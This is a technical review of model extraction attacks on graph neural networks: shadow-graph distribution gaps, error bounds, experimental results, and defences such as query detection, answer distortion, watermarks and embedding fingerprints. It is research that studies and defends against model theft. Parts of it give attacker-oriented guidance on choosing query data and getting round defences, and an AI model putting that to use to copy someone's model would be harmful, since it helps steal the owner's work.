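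A one-layer GCN with a single input feature can't change how much a node's own feature counts relative to its neighbours' average, whichever graph it trains on. When every node has four neighbours, Â gives the node and each neighbour the same weight, so the neighbour average always counts four times as much as the node's own feature. In this example, a GCN surrogate and a GCN target would make identical predictions and do equally badly at low homophily. Real GCNs take many features and can weight some more heavily than others, so they can adapt to some extent. Designs with separate weights for a node and its neighbours, such as the original GraphSAGE, can learn the ratio directly.

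Bao and colleagues analyse a similar model and get a best weight of d(2h − 1), where d is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, the weight is 3.2 when homophily is 0.9 and 0.8 when it is 0.6. These weights are higher because Bao and colleagues assume that every node has exactly the average share of same-label neighbours, which removes the uncertainty about the neighbours' labels.

Losing links also matters in their formula, because an average over fewer neighbours is noisier and should get less weight. In the worked example, if random sampling leaves every shadow node with one neighbour while the target's nodes have four, and homophily is 0.9 in both graphs, the best weight for the shadow graph is 0.59. A rule with that weight scores 92% on the target graph, four points below the best possible. Most of this gap disappears if the experimenter thins both graphs by a similar amount,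 but it would remain for an attacker whose sample is thinner than the owner's data.

Bao and colleagues show that when the features of both classes shift by the same small amount, moving the classifier's cutoff restores all the lost accuracy. Moving the cutoff doesn't help when homophily or degree changes, because the model has already combined the node's features with its neighbours' in the wrong proportions. The best cutoff also depends on class proportions. If 90% of target nodes were +1, the best cutoff would give 93% accuracy on nodes with no links, while a cutoff from a balanced shadow graph would give 84%. In Attack-3, the attacker can't adjust the cutoff for a feature shift or for different class proportions because it has no data from the target graph.

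### What changes when the target answers

When the target classifies the shadow nodes, it applies the weight it learned from its own graph, 0.41, even though homophily in the shadow graph is 0.9. The surrogate trains on those outputs, so it learns a weight of 0.41 instead of 2.35. In effect, the attacker is learning how the target responds to a given node and neighbourhood, and that response is the same whichever community the node comes from.

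With soft labels, the attacker can convert each probability back into a score if the target computed it with the usual logistic formula. In this example, the score is a constant plus one number times x and another times m, so three answers are normally enough to solve for the constant and both multipliers.

With hard labels, the attacker learns only which side of the boundary each node is on, so the choice of nodes matters more. The target's rule and the best rule for the shadow graph disagree on about one shadow node in twelve. In 100 random queries, about eight answers would therefore show that the target gives neighbours less weight than the shadow graph's true labels suggest. These informative nodes are twice as common in the target graph, where the two rules disagree on about one node in six.

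A real graph network has thousands of weights, and a shadow graph may contain no examples that reveal some of them. Each word in Cora has its own row in W₀. If a word never appears in the shadow graph, its column of X is all zeros, so that row has no effect on the training loss. The surrogate's response to the word then depends on its random starting weights, or on any setting that shrinks unused weights towards zero. More queries about the existing shadow nodes would not fix this.

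Spreading the queries out, as Podhajski and colleagues do, can't supply words or neighbourhoods that the data lack. If the service accepts altered graphs, the attacker could add missing words to some profiles or remove links to imitate a sparser community. This would make the attack more like the data-free methods, but it would start from a realistic shadow graph.

Querying therefore helps most when the two communities have similar nodes but different rules. If the target treats "football" as soccer, querying an American profile that mentions football will reveal that. But if American profiles never mention cricket, the attacker will learn nothing from them about how the target treats cricket fans.

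### A bound on the error

Ben-David and colleagues give a general limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one dataset to another. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, their bound is

error on the target graph ≤ error on the shadow graph + d/2 + λ

They call the two datasets the source and target domains. For an attacker without queries, the shadow graph is the source.

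The error on the shadow graph is the only term the attacker can estimate.

The divergence, d, depends on which classifiers the attacker might train. Any two of these classifiers may disagree more often on one graph than on the other, and d is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates. A researcher can approximate d without class labels by training a classifier to tell the two graphs apart, although the divergence in the bound requires a richer set of classifiers than the surrogate's own.

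λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve on the two graphs, adding its error rate on one to its error rate on the other. A large λ means that no classifier of this type works well on both. This term captures conflicts such as the two meanings of "football", which would exist even if the profiles in both communities looked exactly alike.

In the worked example, the surrogate's error on the shadow graph is about 4.5%. The best compromise gives neighbours a weight of about 1 and has a λ of about 22%. A classifier that uses only x and one that uses only m disagree on about 22% of shadow nodes and 42% of target nodes, so d/2 is at least 20%. The bound is therefore at least 47%, while the surrogate's actual error is 22%. A large bound doesn't show that a shadow graph is bad, although a small one would guarantee that it is good enough.

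The measured divergence also depends on the classifier's inputs. In this example x has the same distribution in both graphs, so a classifier given only x could not distinguish them, and the estimated divergence would be zero. The classifier would also need the neighbour average to detect any gap.

The bound becomes simpler when the target answers queries. Let "error" now mean disagreement with the target model, so that low error is high fidelity. The same model supplies the labels on both graphs. If the surrogate's design can reproduce the target exactly, λ is zero, because the target itself is a classifier with no error on either graph. The bound is then

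disagreement on the target graph ≤ disagreement on the shadow graph + d/2

Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same and only the inputs change. The divergence remains because queries don't change which nodes the shadow graph contains. If the surrogate has a different architecture from the target, λ may be above zero, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that fidelity was usually highest when the architectures matched. An attacker who wants accuracy also has to accept the target's mistakes, since the surrogate's error rate can be as high as the target's plus the rate at which the two models disagree.

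### Limits of the bound for linked data

Ben-David and colleagues prove their result for two classes and independently drawn examples. Nodes in a graph aren't independent, since linked nodes tend to have related labels and each is part of the other's input. A community of 1,300 papers may therefore provide much less evidence than 1,300 unrelated papers would.

This affects the sample-size term left out above. Even if the examples are independent, that term is about 79 percentage points for 1,300 nodes from each graph, linear classifiers with two inputs and 95% confidence. This makes the guarantee useless before any other term is added. A GCN with thousands of weights would need far more data.

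Liu and colleagues handle the dependence by imagining picking one node at random from each graph and comparing the distributions of what the model computes for it. This gives the error and divergence terms a clear meaning, but it doesn't make the observed nodes independent. *On the Benefits of Attribute-Driven Graph Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead treats the links and features as fixed and only the labels as random. That suits a study of two particular graphs, but it gives less reason to expect the same result in a third community.

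Fang and colleagues derive a bound designed for graphs and identify separate contributions from the nodes' features, the features combined over neighbours, the contrast between nodes and their neighbours, and the distribution of same-class links. A training method can try to reduce the first three by changing how the model represents each graph. The last is fixed once the attacker has its shadow graph, and it can't be calculated without the target graph's labels.

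## How much does the distribution gap cost in experiments?

In the closest available experiments, classifiers trained on one region of a network were 1 to 29 percentage points less accurate in a distant region. These experiments come from robustness research, because extraction studies have rarely varied the gap deliberately. For attackers who query the target, the most useful results concern a larger kind of graph model trained on several networks. In those experiments, 100 queries from a well-matched network produced a closer copy than 1,000 from a poorly matched one.

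### What extraction studies have varied

Most extraction studies make the shadow graph in only one way and vary something else. Wu and colleagues divided each network by community and varied the size of the shadow graph. Shen and colleagues divided each network at random and varied the number of queries, the type of answer and the architectures. Neither study tried the other's split, and they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the distribution gap by comparing their results.

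To measure the effect of the distribution gap, researchers would have to attack one target using several shadow graphs of equal size from different parts of the network, with the same kind of labels and the same number of queries. No published study appears to have done this for a classifier trained on a single network.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, came close, but used molecules. Each molecule is a small graph with atoms as nodes, and the target assigns a class to the whole molecule. They trained the target on the NCI109 dataset and gave the attacker molecules from NCI109, the similar NCI1, or the less similar AIDS dataset. To compare the datasets, they summarised each molecule's structure in 16 numbers, such as the average number of neighbours per atom, and calculated a score that is zero when two datasets have the same distribution. NCI1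 scored 0.016 against NCI109, and AIDS scored 0.343.

The target in this study also returns an explanation, which is an importance score for each atom. Ma and colleagues trained one surrogate on the target's answers alone and another on the answers and explanations. Both got worse as the datasets grew less alike. With molecules from the AIDS dataset, the correlation between the surrogate's ranking of atoms and the target's was 6.7% with explanations and −0.8% without. In the main experiment, where all the molecules came from NCI109, the correlations were 35.6% and 12.9%.

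Some of that drop may have other causes. Ma and colleagues do not state the number of queries for this test. In most of their experiments it was 30% of the shadow data, so the attacker may have made fewer queries with AIDS than with NCI109, which has about twice as many molecules. The features may also not have matched. NCI1 has 37 feature columns and the other two datasets have 38, so Ma and colleagues added a column of zeros to NCI1. That makes the tables equally wide, but the same column may still represent different elements in different datasets.

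### Link stealing with mismatched data

The most systematic test of mismatched shadow data concerns a different attack. In *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind Attack-3, try to find out whether two nodes in the target graph share a link. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a shadow model on its own graph, using true labels.
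2. It runs pairs of its own nodes through that model. It knows which pairs have links.
3. It trains a second classifier to recognise linked pairs from the shadow model's outputs.
4. It queries the target about two target nodes and gives the answers to that classifier.

The researchers made the matched shadow data by randomly dividing each of six networks in half. For the mismatched data, they used the other five networks. The target and shadow networks could have different numbers of classes, as in the link-stealing attack by He, Jia and colleagues.

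The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random linked pair above a random unlinked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Target network | Classes | Links per node | AUC, matched shadow data | AUC, mismatched shadow data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7 | 2.8 | 0.854 | 0.847–0.867 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 2.2 | 0.814 | 0.737–0.768 |
| DBLP | 4 | 3.0 | 0.837 | 0.782–0.805 |
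| Photo | 8 | 18.8 | 0.876 | 0.863–0.881 |
| Computers | 10 | 20.9 | 0.841 | 0.834–0.845 |
| LastFM | 18 | 8.3 | 0.882 | 0.876–0.882 |

Mismatched data made almost no difference for four of the targets, but it lowered results by 5 to 8 points on Pubmed and 3 to 6 on DBLP. Wu, He and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, since Pubmed and DBLP have the smallest share of possible links actually present. But that share tends to be lower in larger networks, and Cora-ML, which has about as many links per node as DBLP, showed no loss. Pubmed and DBLP also have the fewest classes, so unlinked nodes more often get similar outputs, and the classifier may need a more precise similarity threshold. Six networks are too few to decide between these explanations.

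Using a much smaller shadow graph usually lowered the AUC by only a few points. With 20% of the original shadow nodes, the AUC fell by at most 4 points, and on LastFM it rose slightly. With 10%, it fell by 2 to 6 points on five networks and by 14 on LastFM.

This tolerance probably doesn't carry over to model extraction. A link-stealing attacker only needs to know that linked nodes tend to get similar outputs, which holds for music listeners as well as for medical papers. The attacker can learn this pattern from a shadow model that is wrong about every class in the target graph, but such a model would be useless as a copy of the target.

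### From one region of a network to another

*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) includes the test closest to the case of an attacker who has data from a neighbouring community. The test is meant to imitate collecting data by starting at one node and following links, as a crawler does on a social network.

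They started from the most central node in each network and measured how near other nodes were to it with personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a walker visits them when it follows random links but regularly jumps back to the starting node. The half of the nodes visited most formed the near region. They trained a GCN on 30% of the network's nodes, all from the near region, then used it to classify other near nodes and the 40% of nodes farthest away. The 10% in between served as a buffer.

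Dividing the nodes by region reduced accuracy by an average of 13.6% of its original value across eight networks. Dividing them by popularity reduced it by 4.4%, and dividing them by how densely their neighbours were linked reduced it by 5.5%. The division by region also changed the class proportions most.

The next table gives accuracy in each region for six of the networks, along with the results of three methods meant to make the classifier more robust.

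| Network | Near region, plain GCN | Far region, plain GCN | Far region, Mixup | Far region, ensemble | Far region, DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 84.5% | 72.1% | 78.4% | 75.4% | 65.0% |
| Citeseer | 77.6% | 57.0% | 56.5% | 64.7% | 54.9% |
| Pubmed | 86.8% | 81.8% | 86.2% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Computers | 93.0% | 72.6% | 66.9% | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| Photo | 93.7% | 64.7% | 75.4% | 69.2% | 48.8% |
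| Coauthor CS | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

Mixup trains on blends of two examples, much as *Dagger* does. It recovered about half of the loss on Cora-ML and most of it on Pubmed, but increased the loss on Computers. An ensemble, which averages several GCNs with different random starting weights, helped on all six networks, by 0.5 to 8 points. DANN divides the training nodes into groups and tries to learn representations that don't reveal a node's group. It did worse than the plain GCN on four of the six networks, including Photo, where it was 16 points worse.

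An attacker could use any of these methods, since none requires labels from the far region, but would have to test them on the target graph to learn which works. An ensemble looks like the safest choice, though it recovers only part of the loss.

Changing the architecture had equally mixed results. Bazhenov and colleagues replaced the GCN layers with GraphSAGE layers and made it easier for a node's own information to pass through the network. Accuracy in the far region rose from 81.8% to 87.6% on Pubmed but fell from 72.6% to 63.7% on Computers. GraphSAGE can learn how much weight to give a node's neighbours, but that weight may be wrong for the far region.

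These losses look far worse than those in Attack-3, where a surrogate trained on some communities came within one point of the target's accuracy on the others. One reason may be that Bazhenov and colleagues take a single area around one node, while Wu and colleagues may have put communities from all over the network into both parts.

The comparisons also differ. Wu and colleagues tested two models on the same nodes, while Bazhenov and colleagues tested one model on two sets of nodes. Part of the drop in the second study may have occurred because the far nodes are harder for any classifier. A GCN trained in the far region would show how much of the drop comes from the gap, but that study doesn't include one.

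If the far nodes are no harder than the near ones, the loss also limits fidelity. On Photo, a target trained in the far region would be about 94% accurate there and the surrogate from the near region 65%, so the two could agree on at most 71% of nodes. The limit is 88% on Cora-ML and 99% on Coauthor CS.

The average loss shrank as the near region grew, from 4.7% when it held 70% of the nodes to 1.0% when it held 90%. Bazhenov and colleagues explain that a larger region contains more of the variety in the network. On Cora-ML, however, the loss was still 13.6% at 70%, while at 90% the model did better on far nodes than on near ones. An attacker therefore can't assume that a somewhat larger shadow graph will remove the gap.

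### Students at different universities

Communities within one network still share some links and often some history. A stricter test uses separate networks of the same kind, such as those in Facebook-100, which covers 100 American universities on one day in September 2005. *The spring bounces back* (2020) explains that Facebook was open only to those universities at the time and that very few links joined one to another. Giving the attacker data from one university and training the target on another is therefore close to the ideal case of two communities on the same platform.

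*Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (2022) includes tests in which a GCN was trained on students at three universities and then classified students at Penn, Brown and Texas. There were two classes, so random guessing would be right half the time. With three different sets of training universities, the GCN was 50% to 56% accurate. EERM, a method that alters links during training so the model sees more varied graphs, was 51% to 57% accurate.

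*Taxonomies of Networks* (2010) compared how all 100 networks break up into communities at different scales and found very similar patterns, although the networks range from 762 to 41,536 students. This similarity was evidently not enough for a classifier to transfer.

The features may have been the main problem. The data describe each student by anonymised codes for attributes such as accommodation, and a code for a hall at Penn can't refer to the same hall at Brown. If a model learns that residents of hall 12 usually belong to one class, that knowledge is useless at other universities. The number of columns is the same, but the codes mean different things at each university. A rival would face the same difficulty in converting its own records into the target's format.

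The published figures don't include a GCN trained and tested on data from the same university, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost by testing at a different one. They do show that using data from the same platform and the same kind of user is a weak guarantee of accuracy.

### What more data or adaptation can recover

Collecting more labels may not help with a distribution gap. *Bridging Source and Target Domains via Link Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) tested transfers between citation networks and between blog networks, first with every node in the source graph labelled and then with only 10% of nodes in each class labelled. The results were almost the same. An attacker who trains without queries would therefore gain little from labelling the rest of a mismatched shadow graph.

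The same paper found that methods designed to align the two graphs often barely improved on a plain GCN when the class proportions differed. Its own method, which adds links between the graphs, did better. But like most graph domain adaptation methods, it needs the target graph's nodes, and the attacker in Attack-3 has none.

*Selectivity Matters* (2026) instead removes source nodes that do not fit the target graph. In a transfer between two citation networks, ACM and DBLP, the researchers compared each node's number of links with the typical numbers in the target graph and dropped the worst matches. This worked better than dropping nodes at random or keeping them all. A shadow graph can therefore contain harmful nodes, but an attacker would have to know something about the target graph's links to identify them.

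A more usable idea for an attacker is to train a second classifier that ignores links. In *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on features and links and another on features alone, then averaged their predicted probabilities. When they corrupted the target graph's links, the first model got worse, and the second was more often right where the first was wrong. Across 16 transfers, the combination beat earlier adaptation methods.

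They also derive when averaging helps. Let each model's error be the average squared distance between its probabilities and the correct answer, where the correct class gets 1 and the others get 0. If the feature-only model's error is larger by Δ, and the average squared distance between the two models' probabilities is D, then some mixture beats the graph model exactly when D is greater than Δ. The best weight for the feature-only model is

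α = (D − Δ) / 2D

For example, if D is 0.3 and Δ is 0.1, the best weight is one third. So a weaker model can improve the result if its predictions are different enough. The attacker can train both models on the shadow graph, although the paper's version also adapts the graph model to the target graph. The attacker can't calculate Δ without target labels, so they would have to guess the weight.

The choice of method also depends on what kind of gap exists. *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) examined pairs of citation and blog networks and found that the features differed but similar features still tended to indicate the same class. That would favour the attacker, because a model could learn roughly the right rule from the shadow graph's true labels. However, part of the evidence is a visual check of t-SNE maps for the two largest classes,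 which could easily miss a smaller group of nodes where similar features indicate different classes.

All of these studies train on true labels, so they are relevant to an attacker who never queries the target. In theory, the distribution gap should hurt an attacker who does query less, because the target applies the same rule to every graph. The most direct tests of this use a different kind of target.

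### Targets trained on many networks

A graph foundation model can classify nodes in networks it was not trained on. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* attacks one called GraphCLIP, which was trained on five networks: three of academic papers, one of products and one from Reddit. Each node comes with text, such as an abstract or a product description, which a language model converts into features. GraphCLIP's graph encoder turns a node and its surroundings into an embedding. A public text encoder turns a description of each class, such as "a paper about deep learning", into another embedding, and the model picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the node's.

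The attacker submits pieces of a graph, receives embeddings and trains its own encoder to minimise the squared distance to them. It then attaches the same public text encoder. Unlike the attack by Shen and colleagues, this one has no second step with true labels, so any difference in fidelity between query graphs comes from the target's answers.

The paper gives a condition for this to work on new nodes. It assumes that the surrogate's embeddings are within a small distance ε of the target's on every queried node, and that every new node lies within ε of some queried node according to both encoders. The surrogate's embedding of a new node is then at most 3ε from the target's, because the new node is within ε of the queried node in each encoder, and the two encoders' embeddings of the queried node are within ε of each other. If the two models choose different classes, the surrogate's score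 for its own choice is less than 6ε above its score for the target's choice. The models therefore disagree only on near ties, provided the query graph covers the kinds of nodes on which the attacker will use the copy. A distribution gap matters here when it leaves some of those nodes uncovered.

In the domain-specific scenario, the attacker queries with only one kind of network. The table shows average fidelity on seven networks that the target had not trained on. The first figure is for a GPS surrogate, and the figure in brackets is for a simple GCN. The GPS surrogate is a graph transformer similar to the target but smaller. The academic group includes a network of Wikipedia articles on computer science, and the social group is a single Instagram network.

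| Attacker's queries | Academic test networks | Product test networks | Social test network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 86.7% (84.2%) | 70.1% (60.0%) | 92.0% (70.4%) |
| Products | 87.8% (80.1%) | 77.3% (77.6%) | 69.8% (81.5%) |
| Social | 71.6% (45.8%) | 75.6% (54.5%) | 95.8% (93.3%) |

The paper concludes that surrogates do best in the domain of their queries. This holds for the GCN surrogate, which lost up to 38 points on academic networks when the queries came from Reddit. It doesn't always hold for the GPS surrogate, which copied the target's behaviour on academic papers slightly better when trained on product queries alone than on academic ones. The amount of data may partly explain this, since the product network has 2.4 million nodes, the academic networks 235,000 in total and Reddit 33,000.

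When the attacker doesn't know the training networks, it uses three public networks instead, two of products and one of papers. Average fidelity fell from 85.8% with queries from all five training networks to 82.8% with the public ones for GPS, from 83.0% to 78.6% for a GAT, and from 80.2% to 67.8% for the GCN. The public networks have about a tenth as many nodes as the original five, so having less data may account for some of the drop. The GPS surrogate's average accuracy didn't fall. It was 58.9%, compared with 58.1% with the training networks and 62.4% for the target.

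The GPS surrogate copied the target more closely than its fidelity alone suggests. The target is wrong on 38% of nodes, and by the same bounds as before, the surrogate must have repeated at least 64% of those mistakes. But the losses in fidelity were concentrated where the query networks covered the target's domain poorly. None of the three was a social network, and on Instagram the GCN's fidelity fell from 81.3% to 48.6%.

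A broadly trained target may tolerate a wider gap for several reasons. Its inputs and outputs have a common format, so the attacker doesn't need matching feature columns or classes. It has also learned one way of relating text and links to meaning across papers, products and social media, so its outputs for products can reveal something about how it handles papers. A classifier trained on a single community has not learned to give sensible outputs outside it, so its outputs there may reveal little about how it behaves within that community. GraphCLIP also returns a full embedding for each query, not just a hard label.

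That tolerance was much weaker when queries were limited. In the budget-constrained scenario, the attacker draws a fixed number of queries from either one academic network or a mixture of all three. The target and the test networks also stay the same, so this is the closest thing to a controlled test of the gap. The table gives the average fidelity of a GAT surrogate on the academic test networks.

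| Source of queries | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBN-ArXiv | 73.2% | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| ArXiv-2023 | 58.3% | 66.8% | 76.6% |
| Pubmed | 50.9% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| Mixture of all three | 64.3% | 74.6% | 78.3% |

A tenfold larger budget didn't make up for a poor choice of network. The test networks and the two arXiv networks are mostly about computer science, while Pubmed's papers are about diabetes. The target had trained on Pubmed, among other networks, so overlap with the target's training data clearly didn't make a query graph useful. To copy a model's behaviour on a particular community, an attacker would do better with data that resemble that community.

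Subject matter doesn't explain everything, because the two arXiv networks also gave different results. With 1,000 queries, both gave about 82% fidelity on Cora, but on the Wikipedia network OGBN-ArXiv reached 78% and ArXiv-2023 only 64%. The reason may be the number of links per node, which is 18 in the Wikipedia network, 7 in OGBN-ArXiv and fewer than 2 in ArXiv-2023, so a surrogate trained on ArXiv-2023 queries learns little about how the target handles well-connected nodes. An attacker who can't tell which network fits best could use a mixture, which did worse than the best single source but better than the other two at all three query budgets.

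## What can the model's owner do about it?

An owner can do very little about a rival who trains only on a shadow graph, because that rival never uses the owner's service. If an attacker queries the target, the owner can return less information, look for suspicious queries, or gather evidence that a rival's model is a copy. In recent tests, returning less information barely slowed extraction, query detection often hurt ordinary customers too, and most watermarks weakened or disappeared in the copy. Comparing the models' internal representations has given the best evidence of copying, but it missed about a quarter of the stolen models in one 2026 test.

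### A rival who sends no queries

In Attack-3 the attacker never queries the target, so the owner can't detect queries or distort answers. A watermark, a secret behaviour that the owner trains into a model, would not carry over to the surrogate either, because the surrogate learns nothing from the target. The owner's only protection is how hard it is for the attacker to get a similar graph with labels.

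That protection is weak for citation data and much stronger for fraud detection, where a bank can keep its labels private. Making labels merely scarcer may not help much, since a small share of them worked about as well as the full set in the transfers described earlier.

A rival who has the graph but not the labels has a reason to query, and then the remaining defences become relevant.

### Distorting answers and detecting queries

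Zhao and colleagues tested seven defences that change what the attacker receives. Four treat every customer alike: adding weak noise, adding strong noise, rounding each class score to two bits, and returning only the predicted class. The other three react to suspicious queries. PRADA checks for unusual distances between a customer's queries. Adaptive misinformation gives wrong answers to suspicious queries. Gradient redirection alters the scores to misdirect the surrogate's training.

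In each cell below, the first figure is the defended model's accuracy in ordinary use. The second is the fidelity of a surrogate built by MEA3, the benchmark's version of Attack-3, with a query budget of a quarter of the test set.

| Defence | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 79.4% / 91.4% | 67.6% / 87.6% | 77.9% / 92.9% |
| Strong noise | 79.2% / 89.3% | 66.3% / 84.0% | 75.9% / 91.0% |
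| Two-bit rounding | 73.3% / 84.0% | 53.9% / 72.5% | 77.6% / 93.3% |
| Predicted class only | 79.6% / 91.4% | 68.8% / 88.5% | 78.2% / 93.0% |
| PRADA | 40.2% / 44.1% | 69.3% / 33.6% | 78.0% / 59.8% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 41.0% / 56.1% | 39.8% / 56.2% | 44.1% / 61.1% |
| Gradient redirection | 79.8% / 91.4% | 68.4% / 88.5% | 78.3% / 93.0% |

Returning only the predicted class doesn't reduce accuracy for customers, though they lose the probabilities, and the attacker still gets a very good copy. MEA3's fidelity was exactly the same under gradient redirection, which suggests that this attack learns only from the class, not from the scores that the defense alters. Gradient redirection can be more effective against attacks that use the scores. On RomanEmpire, an attack called CEGA had a fidelity of 65.2% under gradient redirection and 78.2% when the target returned only classes.

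Two-bit rounding does more damage, but it hurts customers as well as the attacker. Two bits allow only four values, so a node's top two classes can tie, and the customer can't tell which one the model scored higher. On Citeseer, compared with returning only the class, two-bit rounding lowered customers' accuracy by about 15 points and the attacker's fidelity by 16 points.

An owner can also give some wrong answers on purpose. Podhajski and colleagues tested a defence that changes the predicted class 10% of the time, and their attack still beat the other attacks they tried. Such a defence would also lower a 96% accurate model's accuracy to roughly 86% for every user. A query cap low enough to stop their attack would restrict many legitimate customers, who would need more than the 100 answers the attack can work with.

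The best results in the table were PRADA's on Citeseer and Pubmed, where it greatly reduced fidelity with no apparent harm to ordinary users. But on Cora it roughly halved the model's accuracy, and on RomanEmpire accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 42.7% when the target returned only classes. Adaptive misinformation reduced accuracy on all ten datasets. Zhao and colleagues report losses of 30 to 45 points on every one, but their own figures show smaller losses on three, including about 8 points on AmazonRatings.

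The low fidelity under these two defences may also exaggerate the protection. The benchmark measures fidelity as agreement with the defended model. If that comparison includes the model's deliberate errors, a surrogate that learned the right class despite them would score lower. Agreement with the undefended model would better measure what the attacker had gained.

A shadow graph could make detection harder, because its nodes are real members of the same network and may look like any customer's data. The benchmark does not clearly support this concern. Under PRADA on Pubmed, fidelity was 59.8% for MEA3, which used real nodes, and 58.1% for a data-free attack that generated its own. But MEA3's nodes probably came from the target graph, so the result is weak evidence of how a detector would treat nodes from another part of the network.

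### Counting the communities a customer has covered

The defence in *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) is more directly relevant to where the attacker's data come from. The owner divides the training graph into communities and calculates the average embedding of each. When a query arrives, the service finds the community whose average is closest to the queried node's embedding. It records which communities each account's queries have covered, and distorts the answers more as that share of the communities grows.

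The defence is based on the idea that an attacker needs varied queries to copy the whole model, while many customers ask about only one part of the network. Xu and colleagues tested the first point on the ACM dataset. Surrogates trained on nodes from across the query graph had higher accuracy and fidelity than those trained on similar nodes, whichever kind of output the target returned. Across six datasets and four architectures, they found that the defence degraded the attackers' copies while preserving performance on ordinary tasks.

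A rival with a single community faces a trade-off under this defence. If its nodes resemble only a few of the owner's communities, the service will distort the answers very little, but the rival will learn only how the target treats those kinds of nodes. A shadow graph varied enough to support a good copy should also trigger more distortion. An honest customer with an equally varied graph, such as an advertiser working across the whole network, would also get more distorted answers.

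### Watermarks that don't reach the copy

The owner may instead accept that copying will happen and try to prove it afterwards with a watermark. To add one, the owner trains the model to give chosen answers to secret inputs. If a rival's model gives the same answers to those inputs, the owner has evidence that it was copied from the original.

Zhao and colleagues tested four designs. BackdoorWM sets certain features of a small share of nodes to a fixed value and trains the model to put those nodes in a chosen class. RandomWM uses randomly generated graphs as the secret inputs. SurviveWM adds a training step meant to make the mark survive extraction, and ImperceptibleWM is meant to make the mark hard to notice. The next table shows verification rates (how often a model gave the secret answers) for the Computers network. The last two columns are medians over seven networks.

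| Watermark | Verified on protected model | Verified on surrogates | Median surrogate fidelity | Accuracy lost | Time to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100% | 59.2% | 71.1% | 3.3 points | 2 seconds |
| RandomWM | 100% | 14.7% | 85.3% | 3.9 points | 35 seconds |
| SurviveWM | 100% | 10.0% | 74.6% | 0.1 points | 2 seconds |
| ImperceptibleWM | 100% | 0% | 84.3% | 1.7 points | 11 minutes |

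Computers has ten classes, so random guessing would give the secret answer about 10% of the time. By that standard, SurviveWM left no evidence in the surrogates and RandomWM left hardly any. Both were also less reliable before extraction than the table suggests. Across the seven networks, the median verification rate on the protected model was 21.8% for SurviveWM and 72.0% for RandomWM.

These losses probably occur because the attacker submits ordinary nodes, and the answers for those nodes need not reveal anything about the secret ones. A surrogate can therefore match the target closely in normal use without learning the mark. Queries from a genuine shadow graph would have the same effect, since real users are unlikely to carry the owner's trigger by chance.

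Results varied between networks. On Pubmed, ImperceptibleWM remained in 39% to 100% of surrogates for eleven of the twelve attacks. On RomanEmpire, BackdoorWM stayed between 0% and 5.9% regardless of the number of queries or the form of the answers.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated two of the tests under conditions close to those of the original papers, to check whether their own protocol had caused the poor results. On MSRC-9, a dataset from the original SurviveWM paper, the watermark verified at 88.2% on the protected model and 5.9% on the median surrogate. BackdoorWM did better on two datasets when the surrogate had the target's architecture and trained on the target's output probabilities. It verified at 70% on Computers and 100% on Pubmed, but at 0% on Citeseer and RomanEmpire. An owner would have to test a watermark on extracted copies of its own model before relying on it.

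Customers can lose more performance than the medians suggest. In *A Robust Watermark-based Fingerprint Framework for GNNs Ownership Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on randomly generated watermark graphs. On the Computers dataset, the models lost between 12% and 21% of their original performance on the original task, depending on the architecture. The researchers attribute this to the random graphs being so different from the real data that it is hard for the model to learn both.

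### Telling a stolen model from an independent one

A fingerprint relies on behaviour that the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to change the training or the answers. The simplest kind records the classes the model assigns to selected nodes and checks whether a suspect model assigns the same ones. One such method in the benchmark, Integrity, found only 48.0% agreement between target and surrogates on Computers and 51.0% on Photo. Agreement is also weak evidence of copying, because honest competitors' models often agree with the target too.

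Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2023), in *GrOVe*, compare embeddings instead. Both parties must have registered a timestamped record of their models before using them. If the owner accuses a rival, a trusted third party then does the following:

1. It trains several surrogates of the target, along with several independent models.
2. It runs a verification graph through all of them and compares each model's embedding of every node with the target's, number by number. If the embeddings are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5), the squared differences are (0.01, 0.16).
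3. It trains a small neural network to tell from these differences whether a pair of embeddings came from the target and a surrogate or from the target and an independent model.
4. It applies that network to the accused model and declares the model stolen if more than half of the nodes look like a surrogate's.

A simple cutoff on the total distance didn't work, because the distances for surrogates and independent models overlapped. The trained network classified about 90% of nodes as similar for a surrogate and about 10% for an independent model, so the exact threshold hardly mattered.

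Embeddings can distinguish between models that mostly predict the same classes, because much of an embedding's content is arbitrary. Two models can store the same information in a different order or on a different scale, as with the hidden units of a GCN. Independently trained models end up with different arrangements, but a surrogate trained to reproduce the target's embeddings ends up with the target's arrangement.

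Waheed and colleagues first checked whether models trained on the same data produce similar embeddings. They used t-SNE maps to compare 54 pairs of models trained on the same data and 54 pairs trained on separate data. They could tell the two models apart in every pair, even when both had the same training data and architecture.

They then measured the method's error rates against the version of Shen and colleagues' attack in which the target returns embeddings. The independent models were trained on exactly the same data as the target, which should make false positives most likely. The method wrongly flagged none of them as surrogates on three datasets, 0.2% on Pubmed, 2.2% on ACM and 3.4% on Photo, and it missed no surrogates. It doesn't reduce the model's accuracy for customers, but preparing the test took between 48 minutes and three hours, 8 to 12 times as long as training the target.

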